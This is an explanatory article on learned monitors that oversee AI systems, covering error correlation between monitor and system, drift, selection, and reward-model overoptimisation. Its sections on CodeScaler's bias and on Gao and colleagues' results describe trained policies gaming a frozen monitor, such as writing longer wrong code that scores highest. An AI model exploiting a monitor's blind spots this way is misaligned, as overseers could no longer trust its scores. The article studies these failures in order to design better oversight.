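# Independence of learned monitors from the systems they oversee, and whether to retrain them

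## What is a learned monitor, and what would make it independent?

A learned monitor is a neural network that judges what another AI system produces. Developers use such monitors to grade a language model's answers during training, and to catch faulty or harmful outputs once people are using the model. Developers also keep training the system being judged, which changes what it writes. A monitor left as it is may then go out of date, while one that is trained further may pick up the system's mistakes. Developers hope to keep the monitor independent, but independence covers three separate properties, and a monitor can have one without the others.

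### A coding model and the network that scores it

The obvious way to grade a program written by a language model is to run it against a set of tests, but good tests are scarce and take a lot of work to write. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tests with a second network, which reads a problem and a candidate program and returns a score without running anything. The coding model is the system, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, and the scoring network, also named CodeScaler, is the monitor.

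The system in their main experiments is Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). To build the monitor, the researchers first trained this model the usual way, with tests, for 250 steps, and kept the programs it wrote after step 100. They counted a program as good if it passed every test and bad if it failed any, which gave 52,574 pairs of good and bad programs for the same problem. They added pairs in which the bad program was written for a different problem, so that the monitor would not reward competent but irrelevant code. Then they trained an existing scoring network, built on Qwen3-8B, on all these pairs, and used the resulting monitor to train Qwen3-8B-Base again from the start, without tests.

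Given one correct and one incorrect program, CodeScaler scores the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues measured this on programs from the same base model and problem set that supplied the monitor's training pairs, so its accuracy on other programs is probably somewhat lower.

### Four kinds of monitor

CodeScaler is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. *VERIRL* (2025), which trains one for the hardware language Verilog, feeds the network's internal representation of the final token (a word or piece of a word) into a linear layer that returns the score. The score gets its meaning from the training pairs. If *r* is the score, the model's probability that program *a* is better than program *b* is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number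 to between 0 and 1. A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score, such as 6, has no meaning by itself.

An AI judge is a general language model with written instructions. Given a question, a response and usually a rubric, it writes a verdict. The judge prompt in *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) awards up to five points for criteria such as relevance and completeness, and asks for a justification of at most 100 words. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) cites such explanations as the advantage of judges over reward models, which give only a number. A judge's accuracy also depends on what else the prompt includes. When *BigCodeArena* (2025) compared models' verdicts on code with some 4,700 human votes, adding the running program's output generally raised accuracy, though that of one large model, InternVL3-78B, fell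 from 57.3% to 46.8%.

A learned verifier has a narrower task, which is to classify whether a response is correct. It typically takes in the question, a reference answer and the response, and outputs YES or NO. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a small general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a verifier just by prompting it, so the line between a judge and a verifier is not sharp. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes how other developers train small dedicated verifiers to reproduce the verdicts of a large model such as GPT-4o, because the small ones cost less to run. Running a program against tests is also verification, but that check is not learned.

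A probe is a small classifier that scores a text for some property, such as harmfulness, using a model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers as it processes the text) rather than the text itself. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested a probe with 5,377 parameters, and in preliminary experiments it beat language models with an estimated 8 billion parameters at recognising harmful prompts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with a small fraction of the computation, provided the activations come from a model that is already running. Google has added probes to its production Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

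### Rewarding, watching, and the case for a cheap judge

Any of these networks can play two roles. It can supply the training reward, so that its scores change the system's parameters, or it can be used only for oversight, so that its scores go to an alarm, a log or a human reviewer. A monitor whose scores never train the system is a held-out monitor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, uses "judge" or "reward model" during training and "monitor" at deployment, and calls all of them "judge models". "Monitor" in the wide sense covers the same networks.

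The distinction matters because bad behaviour may disappear under training against a judge either because the system has improved or because it has learned to behave badly in ways the judge cannot detect. Shah and colleagues point out this ambiguity and therefore advise developers to check a system with different techniques from those they trained it with. A monitor that is not used in training can still exert some pressure if developers pick the version of the system that sets off the fewest alarms, though Shah and colleagues expect this effect to be minor.

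Shah and colleagues cite cost as the reason to use a network as the judge, often one weaker than the system it oversees. Careful human oversight, even with AI assistance, is too expensive to apply to every action in training, let alone in deployment. A modest amount of it may keep the average case safe, but it will miss rare failures. A cheaper judge can cover vastly more inputs but is less accurate, so they want it to have calibrated uncertainty and pass hard cases to a stronger overseer. One candidate for the judge is the previous generation of model, which developers have already aligned.

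CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to choose among eight candidate programs, while a method that writes and runs its own tests took 3.20 seconds. Zhu and colleagues also built smaller monitors. Before this training, the Qwen3 policy solved 25.0% of problems on average over four coding benchmarks. It solved 38.6% after training with the 8-billion-parameter monitor, 37.2% with a 4-billion one, 35.4% with a 1.7-billion one and 37.0% with real tests. Training with a smaller monitor helped less, but even the smallest, a fifth of the policy's size, produced most of the improvement.

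### How the scores change the system

Reinforcement learning for language models repeats a short loop. The policy receives a prompt and samples several responses, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The monitor scores the responses. Training then updates the policy's parameters to make the better-scored responses more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest version, which *Rewards as Labels* (2026) uses, each score is either 1 or 0, and the update reinforces the responses scored 1 and suppresses those scored 0.

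Zhu and colleagues sample eight programs per problem and turn each reward into an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

The update raises the probability of programs that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. If the monitor overrates all eight programs by the same amount, the error cancels and the update is unchanged, but an error that ranks a wrong program above a right one does not cancel.

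The policy here begins as a capable pretrained model, whereas a classical reinforcement learner begins with random behaviour. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers usually want to keep the policy from changing too much. The standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the current policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. A value of zero means that the two models behave alike, and the value grows as the policy comes to favour text that the starting model would rarely have produced. Lambert's *Lecture 10* notes that "KL distance" is a loose term, because KL divergence is not a true metric (swapping the two models can change the value).

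Developers can keep a model close to its starting point during training by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Zhu and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind, with a weight of 0.005, and found that it steadied training with a learned reward. Several recent recipes omit the penalty, and Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, as examples. He connects the change to the growing use of rewards that a program can check. These are much less prone than reward models to overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a higher score still means better output.

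### Freeze, recalibrate, retrain or co-train

While the policy changes, the monitor's developers have four options. One is to freeze the monitor, as Zhu and colleagues did when they kept CodeScaler's parameters fixed while the coding model trained against it.

Recalibrating a monitor changes the score at which it raises an alarm and leaves its parameters alone. This can help a monitor that only watches, if the scores of ordinary outputs have drifted up or down. It would not help CodeScaler, which has no alarm threshold, and changing a threshold cannot correct a monitor that ranks outputs in the wrong order.

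Periodic retraining trains the monitor on the latest system's outputs between rounds of the system's own training. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models go through many such rounds, so there are already pauses in which to retrain the monitor.

Co-training updates the monitor and the system it oversees in the same run. In *RLAnything* (2026), the policy's attempts at a task are also used to train the reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a system that writes critiques, and at every iteration it updates the scorer on human-labelled examples before using it on the rest of the data. These updates are meant to counter distribution shift, in which the system's critiques come to differ from those the scorer was trained on and the scores become unreliable.

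### Three senses of independence

A monitor's errors are independent of the system's if the monitor is no more likely to be wrong on cases the system gets wrong than on cases it gets right. Suppose a coding model fails 20 problems out of 100, and a monitor misjudges 10 of the 100 answers. The monitor lets through 2 of the 20 bad programs if its mistakes are spread evenly across the answers, but 10 if they are all on bad programs. It is 90% accurate in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from accuracy alone whether its errors are independent.

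A monitor has independence of labels if what it learns to call right or wrong does not depend on the system's own judgment. CodeScaler has this property because tests decided which of its training examples were good, even though the examples came from a sibling of the system. Whether it also has independence of errors is doubtful, because monitor and system both descend from Qwen3-8B. The reward model and coding policy in *ReCode* (2025) likewise both start from versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. If the common ancestor misreads a certain kind of problem, both descendants may misread it, and the tests correct the monitor only on misreadings that turn up in its training pairs. How strongly the errors of related models overlap has to be measured. To guard against one judge's systematic errors, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* re-judged some of its results with two judges from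 other model families.

Independent labels can also be poor. Zhu and colleagues built a second version of their monitor on KodCode, a set of problems for which GPT-4o had written both the solutions and the tests. On the CodeForces benchmark, a policy trained with this version solved 11.6% of problems, compared with 16.0% for a policy trained with the monitor built on carefully verified tests.

Labels are not independent at all when they come from the system's own majority vote. The system answers a question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that this did surprisingly little harm at the point it examined, twenty steps into training. The majority was right on only 35% of prompts, yet the update kept 98% of the component that true answers would have given it. With votes from a frozen copy of the original model,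 which were right on 33% of prompts, the update kept only 63%. Labels from an older model can therefore be a worse guide than similarly inaccurate labels from the current one. The comparison does not show that true answers are dispensable, because neither set of votes is an outside label.

A compromise is to obtain true labels for some cases. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) does this and uses the labels to update two classifiers after each step of the policy's training. The labels come from outside the policy, although the classifiers read its internal states.

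Independence from optimisation means that the system has not been trained to score well on this monitor. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight programs for each problem in a contest benchmark, and kept the one that CodeScaler scored highest. The share of problems solved rose from 15.9% to 21.8%. CodeScaler was independent of Llama in this sense, because Llama had never received a reward from it. It was not independent of the Qwen3 policy, which was trained with CodeScaler's scores as its reward. CodeScaler's parameters and the labels behind them are the same in both cases, so this kind of independence depends on both the monitor and the system, and a developer can lose it without changing the monitor.

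### What freezing protects

Freezing a monitor guarantees that nothing the system writes can change the monitor's parameters. CodeScaler, for example, gives the same program the same score on the last day of training as on the first. A frozen probe's score for the same text can still change, because the probe's input is the system's activations, and training the system can change the activations that the text produces.

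Freezing a monitor preserves the errors it shared with the system at the outset. It also preserves errors that only the monitor makes, and the system can adapt to those. Zhu and colleagues documented such errors in CodeScaler. They collected 347 cases in which the top-scored program in a group was wrong, and found that those programs were 28% longer than correct top-scored ones and had 37% more algorithmic keywords. Correct programs that scored lowest in their groups tended to be short. A policy can therefore raise its score by writing longer, denser code that is no more often correct. Each time a long wrong program scores highest in its group of eight, the update makes similar programs slightly more likely, and a frozen monitor will not learn to score them lower.

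In practice this bias did not dominate. Zhu and colleagues extended one run from 250 to 650 steps, and the monitor's score and the share of programs passing real tests rose together throughout. That is good evidence for one lightly constrained 8-billion-parameter policy over a run of that length. But when they trained the same policy on 44,000 problems using the unmodified reward model from which they had built CodeScaler, responses grew much longer, scores dropped rapidly and the training collapsed.

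## How alike are the errors of monitor and system before any retraining?

CodeScaler and its coding policy share an ancestor, which can lead them to make the same errors. Experiments on language models, and an older one on human programmers, suggest that picking a monitor from another model family reduces such shared errors less than one might hope.

### What a correlation costs

Suppose the system is wrong on a share *p* of cases and the monitor on a share *q*. Mark each case 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and let *r* be the correlation between the system's marks and the monitor's. Then

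P(both wrong) = *pq* + *r* · √(*p*(1 − *p*) · *q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the excess. If the monitor and system are each wrong 10% of the time, the square root is 0.09. With *r* = 0, they err together on 1% of cases, so the monitor misses 10% of the system's errors. With *r* = 0.5, they err together on 5.5% of cases, and the monitor misses 55%.

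If the two error rates differ, *r* cannot reach 1. The coding model writes 20 bad programs in 100, and the monitor's 10 mistakes all fall on those 20. Their *r* is only 0.67, although a monitor that makes 10 mistakes could not let more bad programs through.

Most studies of this topic have two models answer the same questions rather than having one judge the other. The results are relevant to monitoring because a monitor that checks an answer by working out its own will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. How often two models give the *same* wrong answer therefore matters more than how often both are wrong.

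### Programs written by separate people

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where several people write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. The promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once each had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

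Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may catch faults found in only one program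 more easily than shared ones. Both ideas could also apply to neural networks.

The experiment covered one small application, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment is only an analogy for a learned monitor, but it shows that keeping two developers apart does not make their errors independent, and a monitor that is a copy of the system lacks even that separation.

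### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer. They used existing multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions). When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. The researchers also found correlated errors when they had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

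These chance rates assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models are to choose the same wrong answer to each question. They also used a compression program to measure how similar the models' writing patterns were in answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the agreement that remained after the correction averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the pairs that differed most. A developer could compare the writing patterns of candidate monitors without any labels, but the relationship is weak (a rank correlation of about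 −0.22 after controls), so this would not replace a direct count of shared errors. The uncorrected figures still matter for oversight, because the monitor will also be prone to wrong answers that every model is prone to.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate which features of a pair of models predict shared errors. On HuggingFace, when both models were wrong, they agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they had the same developer and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. Agreement was also about 5 points higher if each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, where the architecture is often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while the same difference in accuracy added 13.5. Changing supplier may therefore do little to reduce shared errors if the new monitor is as capable as the old one.

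A monitor that starts as a copy of the system matches it on all of these features. The closest example in the Helm data is a pair of Llama models, one of which appears to add vision to a close relative of the other. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are different networks. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

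### Judges favour models like themselves

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree only as often as expected from their accuracies. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near-tie does not count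 as a firm choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because the key contained some of the same mistakes.

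Similarity also affects how much one model can teach another. Goel and colleagues trained strong models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from weaker models of 1 to 3 billion that had already learned each task, across 12 pairs and 15 language tasks. The strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where teacher and student had been less alike beforehand, even after controlling for the gap in their accuracy (a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and gain). A copy of the system would therefore probably mark the system's answers too generously and provide labels that add less. Both results are correlations, though, because nobody has a clean way to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

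More capable models also made more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. The average CAPA value rose with accuracy, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of the rise.

### The trend in 2026 models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges, asking GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses when the right answer was known. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, the three were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one judge was wrong, a second judge was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. With an error rate of 8% and this correlation, the formula predicts about 60%.

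Hossain and colleagues also compared kinds of pairs of judges, adding three Gemini models and five small open models. The table gives the average correlation between the two judges' errors on RewardBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

| Pair of judges | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Two frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 0.42 |
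| One frontier model and one small open model | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Two small open models | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Choosing a frontier judge from another company did not increase independence here. Small open models were more independent, but mainly because they make errors everywhere; they were only 66% accurate on RewardBench. By the formula, a small judge would be wrong on about 43% of the pairs that a frontier model gets wrong, compared with 54% for a second frontier model. It would also be wrong on about a third of the pairs that the frontier model gets right, so the modest gain would come with many false alarms.

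Frontier judges' errors overlap partly because the same items are hard for all of them. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the frontier models found each item, the average correlation fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 on RewardBench and from 0.42 to 0.19 on the safety dataset. Mistakes in the benchmark's labels could also inflate the correlation, because good judges would all disagree with a wrong label. So 0.56 is probably an upper estimate of the correlation between these three models' errors. But even at 0.28, a monitor would miss about a third of the system's errors if both had an 8% error rate.

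### A copy as the monitor

Using an unchanged copy of the system as its monitor amounts to asking the same model twice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared models' errors in rough numerical estimates. On three of its four datasets, the errors in two separate answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with 0.56 to 0.60 for answers from different models. On the fourth, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.37. Errors were not detectably more alike between models of the same family than between other models. These correlations can't be used in the formula because they concern the size of an error rather than whether an answer is wrong, but they show that a second opinion from an unchanged copy adds little.

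Some training makes copies of the same model err differently. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from Qwen2.5-7B with the same reinforcement-learning procedure but different random seeds. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models in the same group. A monitor that starts as a copy of the system and is then trained to judge may therefore make considerably different errors from the system, though this evidence comes from one pair of small models.

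A copy can have a further bias if it judges in the conversation where the work was done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write software patches and then rate them. In a fresh conversation, where the patch arrived as text from the user, the models rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. That fell to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same reply that produced it, mostly because it rated failing patches higher. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch did not have this effect. A developer can avoid the problem by giving the copy a separate conversation. The 99% figure also shows that a model can often recognise a failing patch even though it wrote the patch itself, which correlations between answers to the same question would not reveal.

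### Competence and evidence

A monitor can also look things up. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) used one model both to do tasks and to check the results, without an answer key or a stronger judge. The tasks came from five benchmarks of office and coding work, and the model attempted each task ten times. Two checkers, running on the same model in separate conversations, then examined the attempts. One looked at claims on which the attempts disagreed, and the other at claims they all shared. Both could open source files, recompute figures and run code. In a third conversation, the model weighed the checkers' findings, chose the best attempt and corrected it.

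The average score rose by 6.2 points over a single attempt with Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 6.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. Much of the gain came from evidence. When the same models chose among the ten attempts just by reading them in a single call, they gained only 0.1 and 1.0 points. They gained about 2 points when they had access to the files but no checking procedure, and just over 4 when they used the full procedure but still only chose among the attempts. A copy of the system can therefore be a useful monitor even though it starts with the same knowledge and gaps. Zhang and colleagues did not try an equally capable model from another family, so their results don't show whether a different monitor with the same evidence would have done better.

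The gains came mostly from cases where the model's attempts gave different answers. In one benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that 34% of the values on which all ten of Opus's attempts agreed were wrong. Choosing with the full procedure beat the average attempt by 6.1 points where the attempts differed, but by only 0.6 where all ten agreed. In about 70% of the shared errors that the second checker failed to overturn, it had verified a correct intermediate result but the mistake was in a later step, because the checker tended to stop where the attempts had stopped.

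Zhang and colleagues reduced this weakness by giving the model its failures on practice tasks, along with the benchmark's grades, and having it write checking instructions for itself. On new tasks from the same benchmark, the model scored 11 points higher with these instructions than without them. One instruction was not to treat a recomputation as confirmation when it matches the earlier attempts. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and the correction came from outside labels.

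## What happens to a frozen monitor while the system is trained?

A frozen monitor may become less accurate as the system it oversees is trained, even though its own parameters stay fixed. Two things can go wrong, and each needs a different remedy.

A frozen monitor can face distribution shift, or drift, in which the system's outputs move away from those the monitor learned from. Drift can happen even when the system isn't learning to evade the monitor. For example, if a coding model switches to a better library, a monitor trained on few examples of that library may misjudge both good and bad programs that use it.

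The other problem is selection. Training reinforces outputs that the monitor overrates, such as the long wrong programs that CodeScaler scored highest. Selection favours such outputs even if the system never changes. If a developer samples a hundred answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the monitor has probably overrated it. In reinforcement learning the two problems make each other worse, because reinforcing overrated outputs also moves the system away from the monitor's training data.

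### Drift: a good fit in the wrong place

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data from the old system does not fix drift. The argument assumes that a reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere. Training then finds the parameters with the lowest error on the training pairs, even if they produce larger errors on text that is rare in those pairs. A straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve has the same problem, since a different line would fit better further along.

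As the number of labelled pairs from the starting policy, π₁, grows, the reward model's parameters approach the best values for judging π₁'s outputs. After some training the policy has become πᵢ, and the best values for judging its outputs are in general different. A frozen reward model is therefore an inconsistent estimate of the one the new policy needs, in the statistical sense that it does not converge to the right values however much data it uses. Its errors carry over into the policy's updates, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and time.

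New human comparisons on the latest outputs would solve this, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old pairs and change how much each one counts. They multiply the loss for a pair of responses, *a* and *b*, by an importance weight:

*w* = [πᵢ(*a*) · πᵢ(*b*)] / [π₁(*a*) · π₁(*b*)]

Here π(*a*) is the probability that a policy writes *a* in answer to the prompt. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write *a*, and twice as likely to write *b*, the pair gets a weight of six. On average, the weighted loss over old pairs equals the ordinary loss over new ones. The old labels remain valid because a person's preference between two given responses does not depend on which model wrote them.

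This weighting adds noise. The probability of a long response is a product of many token probabilities, so the ratios can be enormous and a handful of pairs can dominate. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that the new policy was a million times more likely to write than the old one was would count less than 2% more than an average pair.

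Ideally the developer would refit the reward model after every update to the policy, but that takes too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues refitted it periodically, after every 100,000 training samples in their language experiments. A large reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final policies in place of human judges. On a summarising task, a policy with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training, 71.4% with one refit and 73.6% with two. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy improved from 64.9% to 79.8% with two refits, though in a single run.

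Some of this improvement came from a change to the KL penalty rather than from a better monitor. At each refit, the researchers also made the penalty measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one refit raised it to 68.6%, and adding two raised it to 71.7%. Refitting more often, every 50,000 or 25,000 samples, gave worse results, although the theory favours refitting constantly. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this was because each time they refit the monitor, they also reset a helper network that predicts the policy's expected reward, and it then needed time to become accurate.

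Reweighting also cannot help, whatever the value of *k*, if the policy discovers a trick that appears in none of the old responses, because no labelled pair containing that trick is available to weight more heavily.

### Selection: the winner's score is too high

Best-of-*N* sampling, in which a developer draws *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, shows selection without drift. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple result about it. Let *S* be the monitor's score and *Q* the response's true quality, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they are jointly normal with correlation *r*. Then

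*Q* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²) · *E*

where *E* is also standard normal and independent of *S*. The choice among the *N* responses uses only their scores, which carry no information about *E*. The chosen response's *E* is therefore still 0 on average, and

expected *Q* of the chosen response = *r* × expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws

If a monitor has *r* = 0.5 and chooses from a hundred draws, the chosen response scores on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean but is only 1.25 above it in quality. With a thousand draws, the score rises to 3.24 and the quality to 1.62. The gap between score and quality grows from about 1.25 to 1.62, but quality still improves.

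A weak monitor needs many more draws to achieve the same gain. With a perfect monitor, the developer gains 1.42 standard deviations from eight draws. To gain as much with *r* = 0.5, the developer needs an expected maximum of about 2.85, which takes roughly 270 draws. Reddy M and Karmakar also derive a shortcut, *N* to the power 1/*r*², which is accurate only when *N* is very large. It would give 4,096 draws here, and they warn that it overstates the number needed at practical sizes.

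The model explains why true quality falls short of the score, but not why quality would eventually fall. As long as *r* is positive, each extra point of score corresponds at every score level to *r* extra points of quality. Quality can fall only if this relationship reverses at high scores, so that the highest-scoring responses are worse than those with moderately high scores.

Whether a frozen monitor breaks down depends on the monitor and the task. Reddy M and Karmakar first tested a crude monitor on tiny programs built from six arithmetic operations. It judged each program by its length and by which operations appeared, alone or side by side. The quality of the programs it chose peaked at about 512 draws and had fallen to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 2,048. Choosing programs by running them reached 0.83. In a much larger space of about ten billion programs, quality levelled off with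 a similar monitor instead of collapsing. With a stronger monitor, which had a correlation of about 0.77, quality was still improving at 4,096 draws.

The problem was milder in language models that judged Python programs without running them. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two programs, its picks achieved 84% of what running the tests would have achieved. With 32 programs to choose from, that fell to 73%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

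Recalibration does not help with selection, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Reddy M and Karmakar recalibrated the scores of their judge, Haiku, to match test results. This cut the average error on new problems by 30% but increased the error in the worst cases. Haiku's scores were too low on average, so recalibration raised them, including those that were already too high.

### The rise and fall of true quality

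*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy trains against a frozen reward model. The researchers, at OpenAI, could not afford enough human ratings, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' responses. Ackermann and colleagues later used the same method.

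The gold score rose and then fell, while the frozen model's own score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the curves with two formulas, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the gain in gold score, α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β reflects how quickly exploitation of the monitor reduces that gain. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles the best achievable gain and lets the policy reach four times the KL divergence before the gold score starts to fall. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1.

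These are fitted curves with no theory behind their shape, and the reinforcement learning formula fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to *n* = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so this raised the upper limit of the tested KL range from about 6 to about 10.

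Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Policy size made surprisingly little difference, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues thought that this could depend on their training settings.

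Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall in quality. If the score is true quality plus noise of this kind, quality must keep rising with the score, as in the best-of-*N* derivation. The fall therefore requires a different distribution of errors, or a mechanism other than noise. Drift is an obvious candidate, because a policy far from its starting point writes text on which the monitor's errors may be larger and all in the same direction.

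More recent work asks how far a given amount of data can take a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min{log *M*, *K*})

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The logarithm comes from the same source as in best-of-*N*. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* responses. At best, the comparisons reveal which of those is best, and the expected maximum of *n* normal draws grows like √(2 log *n*).

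A frozen monitor has a fixed *M*, so the formula implies a limit on what the policy can gain from it. Once *K* reaches about log *M*, further training adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. Raising the limit takes a lot of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* but increases the achievable gain by only about 41%. The proof assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the set, whereas a real reward model generalises to new text, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

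### Several frozen monitors instead of one

An early remedy was to train several reward models and distrust responses that they score differently. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

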